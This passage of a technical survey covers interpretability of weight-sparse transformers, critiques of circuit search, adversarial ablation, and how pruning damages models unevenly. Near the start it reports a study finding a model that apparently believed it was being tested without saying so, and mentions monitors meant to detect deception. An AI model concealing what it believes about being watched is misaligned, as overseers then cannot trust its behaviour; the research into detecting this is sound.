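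Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions reflect the urgency of other work as well as the limits of sparse features, so they don't show whether any particular feature is faithful. They do lower the standard a tool has to meet, since a monitor that reliably detects deception can be useful even if it explains little else about the model.

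Some newer work translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such translations to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 apparently believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. They checked these findings with independent methods because the autoencoders' training doesn't explicitly reward faithful translations.

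## Networks trained with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which almost every connection weight is exactly zero, instead of fitting a sparse description to a dense network. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons, and a person can follow its connections one at a time. The explanation describes the network that makes the predictions, so there is no reconstruction error. But someone still has to find the connections that matter for a particular task, and most doubts about faithfulness concern that search.

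### Training the network and finding a circuit

The models resemble GPT-2 and learned to predict Python code. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. This rule sets the number of nonzero weights directly, without an L1 or L0 penalty. A smooth approximation of the L0 penalty did slightly worse at every level of sparsity they tried. They also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

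They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For example, it has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, or remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, channels of attention heads, and the places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream (the running vector at each position, to which every layer adds its output). Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes.

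There are far too many combinations of nodes to try them all, so the search learns a mask. Each node $i$ gets a number $\tau_i$, and the node stays in the circuit if that number is positive:

$$\tilde x_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\mu_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + k\sum_i m_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation, $\mu_i$ is its average over the training data, and $k$ is the penalty for each node kept. The on-off rule has no useful slope, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve to decide which way to move each $\tau_i$. The search does not change the weights. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86 for the right answer.

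The sparse models needed circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly hurt performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Gao and colleagues preferred mean ablation to resampling from a paired prompt. Resampling keeps whatever the two prompts share. In the variable task, both prompts use the same variable name, so with resampling the search could have omitted the part of the circuit that copies the name.

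### Two circuits read by hand

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP computes two numbers from the token that opens the string. The first is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it indicates where the string began. The second is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, and its query at the end of the string is a positive constant.

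Suppose the key is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 50 other tokens, and the query is 8. Softmax then gives the opening mark a weight of $e^8/(e^8+50)$, or about 0.98. If the value there is 1, the head outputs 0.98 and the model closes the string with a double quotation mark. If the value is −1, the head outputs −0.98 and the model uses a single one. In this example, a reader can see which token the head attended to from the attention weight, and what it copied from the value.

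This account is slightly simplified. Gao and colleagues found that replacing the query with a constant on all of the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The constant therefore captures most but not all of what the head does. Some of the nodes are also used outside this task.

The bracket counter decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head gives almost equal weight to every token, so it computes the average of a signal $b_j$ that is present only at opening brackets:

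$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j$$

A second head compares this average with a threshold. If the average is above the threshold, the head signals a nested list. Otherwise, it attends to a sink and contributes little. If $b_j$ is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a 10-token nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a 10-token flat list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But a 40-token nested list with two opening brackets averages only 0.05, so the head fails to detect it.

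If the circuit works this way, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it should close too many brackets when a comment before a flat list contains stray opening brackets. Both errors occurred. The errors on long lists closely followed the size of the signal that carries the average, and dense models of similar ability made them too.

These predictions are better evidence than a low task loss because they concern inputs that were not used to find the circuit, and because the test on long lists used the full model. They support the averaging step in particular. The shared failure suggests that dense models also average brackets, but a dense model could lose track of a long list for other reasons.

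Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, read them by hand, and spent about a day on each. For the bracket counter, they also removed redundant parts and rescaled two signals to compensate. The six channels in their final account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the 59 channels and neurons it omits have another 1,217 edges.

### What sparsity costs

With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, because there are more positions where training can place those weights. Widening the model takes more computation, however, and Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run.

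These networks are inefficient partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for such blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect this kind of model ever to match the most capable ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists in November 2026.

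A stricter test of faithfulness replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on the training data, not just with its average. The paper reports that in early experiments, this test was much harder for its circuits to pass.

### Small circuits that the full model doesn't use

In February 2026 Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she", whichever matched a name, and another was to choose between "him" and "her". On both tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked readable. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. Drori then tested whether the circuits described what the full models did, and found four problems.

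The first test used a nonsense task. Where the text called for a pronoun, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95 percent of these right. The sensible version of the task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense version was harder to produce, but 30 nodes is still very few. The model could not plausibly have learned this rule from stories, so deleting nodes had created a new behaviour. Drori had reason to expect this, because earlier work had found masks that make even vision networks with random weights perform well.

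An account of a circuit for the sensible pronoun task would leave out how the full model finds the name. In the full model, an attention head attends strongly to the name. The circuit contained none of that head's query or key nodes, so the head spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still worked because its value nodes were active almost only on names.

Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was positive on men's names in the full model, but negative on women's names in the circuit. That change may be fairly harmless. If the search had deleted a part that adds 1 on every name, values of 1 for men and 0 for women would become 0 and −1, and the node would still separate the two groups just as well. Two other changes are less likely to be harmless. In one circuit, a node's activation at the last word depended on the gender of the first person named, and in another, a node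 distinguished questions from statements. In the full models, neither node made that distinction at the point where the circuit used it.

The last test used new inputs. The sentence "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him". When searching for circuits, Drori used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can get these sentences right either by matching the pronoun to the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. If Peter replaces Mia, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

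The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they were the same, so it must have relied mostly on the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule instead, giving the right pronoun a probability near 0 on same-gender sentences. Other runs generalised well, so the random start alone could determine which explanation a researcher found.

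### How normalisation lets a few nodes stand in for many

Drori traced part of the problem to layer normalisation, a standard step that divides a vector by a measure of its size before passing it to the next layer. If a circuit leaves out most of what the network adds to the residual stream, the vector shrinks, and dividing by this smaller size enlarges whatever is left.

Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the rest of the network adds 10 at right angles to it. The vector's length is $\sqrt{10^2+10^2}$, or about 14.1, so dividing by it gives the right answer a strength of 10/14.1, or 0.71. Now suppose only three of the 100 nodes are kept, adding 0.3 in total, and the rest of the vector also falls to 0.3. The length is about 0.42, and 0.3/0.42 is again 0.71. The three nodes produce the same output as all 100, so the other 97 look irrelevant.

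Recording the divisor from the full model and using it in the circuit prevents this. In the example, the three nodes would then give only 0.3/14.1, or 0.02. When Drori froze the divisors this way, the circuits that reached a given loss became much larger.

Freezing the divisors didn't reliably make circuits more faithful. On the "him" or "her" task, circuits from a larger model generalised better to same-gender sentences when the divisors were frozen, but circuits from a smaller model generalised worse. Drori found the smaller model's result surprising and suggested that unlucky search settings might explain it. Gao and colleagues also rescaled each circuit's final scores after the search, which is another way to restore confidence lost in a small circuit's predictions.

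### What the critique leaves standing

Drori's conclusion is about the search, not sparse training. The four tests show that a low task loss and a small number of nodes don't identify a small faithful circuit. None of them shows that a sparse model lacks such circuits or that its weights are hard to read.

The results also depend on what the search puts in place of deleted nodes. Drori used zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. In hindsight, Drori thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. The failures therefore don't carry over directly to the string-closing circuit or the bracket counter, and the bracket counter led to correct predictions about the full model. The same caution applies to other kinds of sparse model. *Sparse Transformer*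 (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights, and reports circuits with a median of 12 neurons, also found by setting everything else to zero.

The 16-fold difference in circuit size is more vulnerable to flaws in the search method. The same kind of search found the circuits in both the sparse and dense models, and if it exploits shortcuts, it may find better shortcuts in one kind of model than in the other. Drori recommended repeating the comparison with a more faithful search.

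### Deleting nodes in many combinations

A search that deletes everything outside the circuit at once tests only one combination of deletions. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so the search can discard them as irrelevant, although deleting either one alone would change the score by 5. A large network has many such pairs and groups that a search could discard this way.

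The remedy is to require that irrelevant parts stay irrelevant however one removes them. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), it should be possible to remove an unimportant part fully or partly, alone or with any others, without changing the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give each part $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 and multiply it by

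$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. If its importance is 0, its strength can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on $r_c$. Stochastic ablation draws $r_c$ at random, while adversarial ablation searches for the values that do the most damage. In the example above, adversarial ablation would delete the part that adds 5 and keep the one that subtracts 5, showing that both are important.

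Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to an ordinary dense language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". A circuit of six parts raised this to 0.895 with everything else deleted, and to 0.969 with random ablation. The circuit also had an appealing interpretation, in which one path carries the gender of "princess" and another encodes that a pronoun often follows "lost".

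Under adversarial ablation, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. A search that included adversarial ablation kept 150 parts. A search that used random ablation kept 14, and the probability still fell below 0.0005 under adversarial ablation, so random ablation was not a sufficient safeguard in this case.

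In another example, which doesn't depend on accepting the adversarial test, the model has to close an angle bracket and gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Deleting certain second-layer attention outputs from the full model lowered this to 0.015, so they clearly mattered. Deleting the same outputs from the circuit, with all the other parts outside it deleted as usual, left the probability at almost exactly 1. When those other parts were adversarially ablated instead, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the full model.

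An adversary can also be too strong, because every network contains small stray effects that a search with enough freedom could line up to break even a faithful circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore made the adversary use the same settings for a whole batch of texts when they measured robustness. Their decomposition held up fairly well against 20 steps of this search but collapsed at 160. They don't think complete robustness would be desirable, so it remains unclear how strong an adversary a faithful circuit should survive. The larger circuits are also incomplete. For "The prince lost", a circuit of 160 parts gave "his" a probability of 0.383 under adversarial ablation, compared with 0.512 in the full model.

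### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without searching for circuits. They set a single weight to zero in the full model and record where in a large body of text the predictions change. A language model then uses those places to write short rules, as Python code, for when the weight matters, such as when the current word is "import" or "from".

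To test a rule $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. With $\text{CE}_0$ for the model's normal loss, $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ for the loss without the weight and $\text{CE}_f$ for the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies, they compute

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

They also compute the recovery when the weight is present only where the rule does not apply, which should be close to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.0000 normally and 2.0010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.0009, recovery there is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the first recovery and 1 minus the second, here 0.9, and a weight passes at 0.75. A rule can apply to at most half of the text, because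 otherwise a rule that always applied would get a perfect score.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The first model comes from Gao and colleagues and the next two from Drori. Pythia-70m is an ordinary pretrained model. The last column includes only weights that scored reliably well on ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Robust over ten samples |
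|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they make the fairest comparison. Sparsity raised the robust rate about sixfold between them. Among the sparse weights with the largest effects, roughly a quarter passed the test. Drori's critique largely does not apply to this result, because the test removes one weight at a time, so deletions cannot be chosen to cancel out. Like leave-one-out, the test can miss weights that have the same function. This may partly explain the low rates in dense models, which spread their computation over many weights.

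The rules can be specific. For example, one neuron that responds to numbers relies on different input weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. But in every model, most of the nonzero weights failed the robust test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's claim that most parameters of a sparse model have an explanation is true mainly because most of those parameters are zero.

Some weights fail because the rules are too simple. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit matters only inside an open string. Its best score was −0.98 with rules based only on the current token, and 0.83 with rules that could also use the previous eight tokens. Absolute rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the order of the four models stayed the same. Even a perfect rule can't replace a circuit, because it describes only when a weight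 matters, not what it computes.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Almost all models in use are dense, so a sparse model's circuits would be more useful if dense models had similar ones. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) looked for similar circuits in a dense model and one with 75 percent of its weights at zero, both trained to choose the next step of short logical proofs. They measured the overlap between two top-ten lists as the number of items the lists share, divided by the number of distinct items across both.

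For attention heads, the overlap was 0.67, largely because of how the procedure broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the procedure took them in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.16, about the same as for random selections that took the scores into account.

These figures don't rule out a common algorithm. Two trained networks can put the same step in different heads, just as two programs can give the same variable different names. Comparing groups of connections avoids this problem, and their overlap did exceed the random baseline at other levels of sparsity. The study does weaken the case for reporting a single overlap figure as proof that two models share a circuit.

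Gao and colleagues tried to train a sparse model to resemble an existing dense one. They connected the two with bridges before every attention and MLP step, which translate activations between the models in both directions. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards combinations of the early layers of one model and the late layers of the other for making the same predictions as the dense model.

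The researchers used the bridges to carry a change from the sparse model to the dense one. In a prompt where a string opened with a double quotation mark, they set the sparse model's signal for quote type to the value it has for a single quotation mark, then translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second case, they altered a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was in the expected direction but weaker.

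This shows that the sparse model's signal corresponds to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model finds the opening mark with the same key, query and value. Training also covers only runs that switch models once, so the two models could still divide up the work differently between switches. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest bridges for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, where a sparse model wouldn't have to imitate everything.

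A cheaper route is to rewrite the dense weights themselves. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices:

$$\min_{A,\,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h \lVert hW - hAB \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A \rVert_0 + \lVert B \rVert_0 \le K$$

Here $h$ is a typical input to the matrix and $K$ is the number of nonzero weights allowed. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from some inputs and writes to some outputs. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix of ones has 10,000 nonzero weights, but a single unit that adds all 100 inputs and sends the sum to all 100 outputs computes the same outputs with 200.

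Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with factorized versions that had about 68 percent fewer nonzero weights. Errors added up across layers and the loss was 3.90, but adjusting the remaining weights lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The factorization and adjustment used 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model. The smaller figure excludes the text used to train GPT-2, so it covers only the data needed to convert an existing model.

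On two of four tasks, circuits from the converted model and the sparse model were about equally small. On the other two, removing the sparse model's circuits hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, while removing the converted model's circuits hurt performance as expected. Yan and colleagues rank units by their estimated effect and keep the top ones, which leaves less room than a learned mask for effects that happen to cancel. But they then replace all the other units with averages at once, and they report no adversarial test.

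They also compared the sparse factors of one matrix with exact factorizations into dense factors, which needed more edges for the same performance. Part of the sparse factors' advantage is automatic, because a unit in a dense factorization connects to nearly every input and output.

The converted model only approximates the original, and different settings can produce different units from the same matrix. In the largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, the conversion replaced only one matrix.

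## What pruning does to a trained network's behaviour and computation

Pruning also sets most of a network's weights to zero, but it does so after the network has been trained, sometimes with a little further training to repair the damage. Gao and colleagues zeroed weights during training, so the remaining weights could adapt while the network was still learning. People usually prune a model so that it takes less compute to run. If circuits shrank along with the number of weights, pruning would also make existing networks readable with little extra compute.

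The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which also considers the input that each weight multiplies. The score of the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ on sample data, called calibration data. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has a norm of 1, while another is 0.2 and its input has a norm of 10. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.2 weight first, but Wanda scores the weights 0.5 and 2, so it would delete the 0.5 weight first. Wanda ranks weights separately for each output and needs no retraining, but which weights it keeps depends on the calibration data.

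### Averages that hide losses

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) gave the classic warning about pruning in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of sparsity, gradually removing small weights during training. They then tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had changed more or less than overall accuracy.

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images whose usual label changed |
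|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The test used a 5 percent significance level, so about 50 classes would show a significant change by chance. The 68 classes that did so at 30 percent sparsity are therefore weak evidence of an effect, but the 170 at 50 percent reflect a real one, even though overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On average, the classes that lost accuracy lost far more than the others gained.

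The last column counts images for which the most common prediction of the 30 pruned models differed from that of the 30 unpruned models. These images were already hard for the unpruned models, which got about 40 percent of them right, compared with 77 percent of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they found a wrong or inadequate label on 20 percent of these images and 9 percent of the others. Some of the changes may therefore be between two defensible labels.

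A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), used celebrity photographs and found that attributes rare in the training data were over-represented among the images most affected by compression.

### Pruned language models

Similar gaps appear in recent language models. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it questions about short passages in several languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. *M-Wanda* (2025) also found that under-represented languages suffered the worst damage, while English did not when the calibration text was English. One possible reason is that inputs that matter mainly for Swahili are small on English text, so Wanda gives their weights low scores.

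Pruning can leave a model able to recognise an answer that it can no longer write. Wen and colleagues tested questions that the original model could answer both in its own words and by choosing from four options. After pruning, the model could still choose the right option but no longer write the answer for 39 percent of these questions in Swahili and 12 percent in English. In such cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. A multiple-choice benchmark would miss this loss, though the scoring of written answers may exaggerate it. In one example, the pruned model dated the discovery of the Azores to "the 15th century", which counted as wrong because the expected answer was "Around 1427". In smaller Qwen models, pruning harmed multiple-choice answers at least as much as written ones.

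Reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before answering, often fail after pruning because they don't stop writing. Nguyen, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that it had solved before pruning. Raising sparsity from 50 to 60 percent increased the share of attempts that never finished from 3.8 to 16.8 percent, while the share with a wrong final answer rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent. At 60 percent sparsity, 41 percent of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, usually near the beginning.

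Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the pruned model could still recognise a stopping point by feeding it the unpruned model's reasoning. At the point where the unpruned model had stopped, the model with 60 percent sparsity gave the stop marker a probability above 0.9, but at 70 percent sparsity the probability was about 0.04. Moderate pruning therefore mostly affected whether the model reached a stopping point, while heavier pruning also damaged its ability to recognise one.

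How much accuracy a model loses to pruning depends on the benchmark. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost 1.9 points on GSM8K's school problems but 14.0 on AIME's competition problems. It also wrote twice as much reasoning on the school problems. Calibrating on chains of reasoning helps. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) reports keeping up to 95 percent of the original accuracy at 50 percent sparsity with this method.

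*Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) tested models on questions about social groups where the right response is "unknown" because the given text doesn't contain the answer. Removing half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 3.5 percent, but its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28 to 52 percent. Gemma and Phi showed almost no change in stereotyped answers at 50 percent sparsity. At 70 percent they gave many more, but their perplexity also rose more than fourfold, so the damage would have been easy to notice. Gemma's rate of stereotyped answers at that sparsity, 33 percent, was also what random guessing among three options would give. The evidence that pruning can increase bias without a large rise in perplexity therefore comes mostly from Mistral.

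Pruning can also damage speech recognition unevenly. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that removing four encoder layers from Whisper widened the gap in error rates between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 18.0 percentage points. The ratio hardly changed, because both error rates rose. But some losses may be welcome. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing attention heads that contributed little to a benchmark made models reproduce less of their training text word for word, while their scores on that benchmark held up.

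### A circuit that stays in place but fails

These studies measure outputs, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, examined a known circuit of 26 attention heads inside GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences like the earlier one about John buying flowers for Mary, where the right name is the one that has appeared only once. Removing 30 percent of the MLP neurons, while leaving every head in place, reduced the share of sentences in which the model preferred the right name from 94.8 percent to 17.7 percent. After the pruning, one head that normally copies the right name gave 0.60 of its attention to the wrong name and 0.12 to the right one.

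Checking that all the circuit's heads were still present would not have revealed this failure, but measuring perplexity would have, since it rose from 11.5 to 74.6. The study is small, and the paper contradicts itself about whether the removed neurons had the smallest or the largest weights.

### Comparing pruned and unpruned computation

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether pruning makes a network's computation simpler. The main model was DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Zhang pruned 70 or 90 percent of its weights with Wanda, then finetuned the rest for two epochs, either on the correct labels or to imitate the original model. Zhang's evaluation, IMPACT, compares models by their weights, neurons, sparse autoencoder features, class circuits and maps of important pixels.

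Finetuning changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy on the labels as a control. Zhang measured how well the neurons most important for a class distinguish it from other classes, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). The score fell from 0.853 in the original model to 0.791 after pruning to 70 percent and finetuning on labels, but finetuning alone accounts for the drop, since the control scored 0.773.

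The weights did become more modular, meaning that they split more cleanly into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. Zhang divided the units of each MLP into 12 groups $V_i$ and computed

$$\text{cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{W(V_i,\bar V_i)}{\text{vol}(V_i)}$$

The cut is the sum, over 12 groups, of the share of each group's connection weight that leads outside the group. The modularity gap is the average cut of shuffled copies of the weights minus the cut of the real weights. It rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 at 70 percent sparsity and 1.03 at 90 percent, while the control stayed at 0.27. At a gap of 1.03, the average share leading outside a group is about 9 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies. Most of the increase at 70 percent sparsity came from which weights pruning removed, not from the values of the remaining weights.

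### Circuits at equal fidelity

For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about whether an image belongs to the class when every other node is set to its average. The model has 74,160 nodes, mostly individual units at eight points in each layer. Zhang learned a mask, as Gao and colleagues did, but added safeguards against the problems that Drori found. The search rewards a circuit for matching the model's decisions rather than the labels, and it stops layer normalisation from amplifying the few remaining nodes.

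A circuit can also look small because it reproduces its model poorly. Zhang therefore compared circuits at equal fidelity, measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a model assigns 10 percent of images to a class, a circuit that always outputs "no" agrees with it 90 percent of the time, but its $\kappa$ is 0. For each class, Zhang took the lowest $\kappa$ among the compared models' circuits and trimmed the other circuits to that level.

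The table shows results for the original model and the pruned models finetuned on labels. The last row follows from the one above it.

| Measure | Original | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit nodes, as a share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit weights, as a share of surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Circuit weights, as a share of the original model's weights | 22.8% | about 7.3% | about 2.5% |

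In all four models pruned with Wanda, circuits of about 11,100 nodes grew by roughly 420 to 620 nodes, or 0.57 to 0.84 percent of all nodes. Measured by weights, the same circuits look 3 to 9 times smaller than those in the original models, because pruning deletes weights throughout the network. If a circuit has 100 nodes with 50 incoming weights each, removing 70 percent of the weights leaves 1,500 instead of 5,000, but someone trying to understand the circuit still has 100 nodes to interpret. Having fewer connections to trace at each node may help a little.

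None of Zhang's checks found a clear decrease in circuit size after pruning, but the evidence that circuits grow is weaker. Finetuning alone added 0.24 points to circuit size, and pruning to 70 percent sparsity added another 0.58. Some of this growth may reflect fragility, since a fragile model may need a larger circuit just to stay accurate under ablation. When Zhang set a random 10 percent of nodes to their average activations, the original model kept 76 percent of its accuracy, the models pruned to 70 percent kept about half, and those pruned to 90 percent kept almost none. When Zhang used activations from other images instead of averages, circuits at 70 percent sparsity were still larger, but those at 90 percent showed no clear difference.

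The fragility of pruned models also distorted a standard test of heatmaps, which deletes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. A faster fall is taken as a sign of a better map. Confidence fell faster in pruned models, but it also fell faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. The maps' advantage over random order shrank from 0.18 in the original model to 0.01 at 90 percent sparsity.

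### Putting the weights back

The size comparison is informative only if the circuits contain what the model uses. To test this, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70 percent without finetuning, then restored some of the deleted weights for one class at a time. If a class depends on its circuit, restoring the weights between that circuit's nodes should repair more damage than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere.

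After pruning with Wanda, restoring the weights in the class's circuit, 3.6 percent of the weights in the model's layers, reversed 93 percent of the total loss in log-probability for the correct classes. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random nodes reversed at most 42 percent. For the class "American alligator", pruning lowered accuracy from 92 to 48 percent, and restoring its circuit's weights brought it back to 92 percent.

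The rest of the model keeps running in its pruned form during this test, so the evidence doesn't depend on replacing everything outside the circuit with averages. Classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy at 90 percent sparsity, which helps to explain the uneven damage that Hooker and colleagues found. But the test covers only circuits from the original model, so it doesn't validate those found in the pruned models. It also doesn't show that every node in a circuit is needed. Repeated searches on the same model gave circuits of similar size but with partly different nodes, so the exact list of nodes is less reliable than the size.

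### Why sparse training can still give smaller circuits

Zhang's result conflicts less than it seems to with the 16-fold smaller circuits of sparsely trained language models, because that figure counts connections, and the pruned circuits also have fewer connections. Part of the 16-fold difference could therefore come from sparse models having fewer connections everywhere. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because some of their circuits also have very few nodes, such as the 12-node circuit that closes a string. However, that circuit may be small partly because closing a string is a much narrower task than recognising an alligator.

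Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. For example, a dense network might recognise alligators by adding up weak evidence from 40 neurons. Pruning could remove some of each neuron's connections and still leave the evidence spread over all 40. Limiting connections during training encourages the network to gather the evidence in fewer places. Magnitude pruning and Wanda don't encourage this reorganisation because neither uses information about which class a weight serves.

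Two other results fit this explanation. Zhang cites earlier work in which image classifiers trained to have modular weights did have smaller class circuits. Yan and colleagues rewrote the weights of trained language models as sparse factors, and the resulting circuits needed fewer units and connections than circuits of transcoder features to reach the same performance. Because their method creates new units and pruning keeps the old ones, a trained network may have a simpler description that deleting weights can't reveal.

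The studies also differ in their models, tasks and search methods, any of which could contribute to the contrast. Zhang proposes testing this more directly by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch and checking whether its class circuits have fewer nodes.

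## Distilling a network into trees, rules and additive models

Unlike a pruned network, which keeps many of the original network's weights, a surrogate such as a decision tree contains none of them. Only training connects the surrogate to the original network, or teacher. Researchers choose a set of inputs, record the teacher's output for each one, and fit the surrogate to those outputs instead of the true labels. They then measure fidelity on other inputs. Hinton and colleagues trained neural networks as students, but the students here are models that people can read. Because fitting the surrogate requires only the teacher's outputs, the method also works when a company keeps its model's weights secret.

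### Decision trees

A decision tree asks a short series of questions about an input, such as whether a patient is over 60, and gives an answer at the end of each path. Ordinary methods for growing trees run short of data because each question splits the examples among more branches. If 300 patients are split evenly at each question, fewer than 40 remain for each question at the fourth level.
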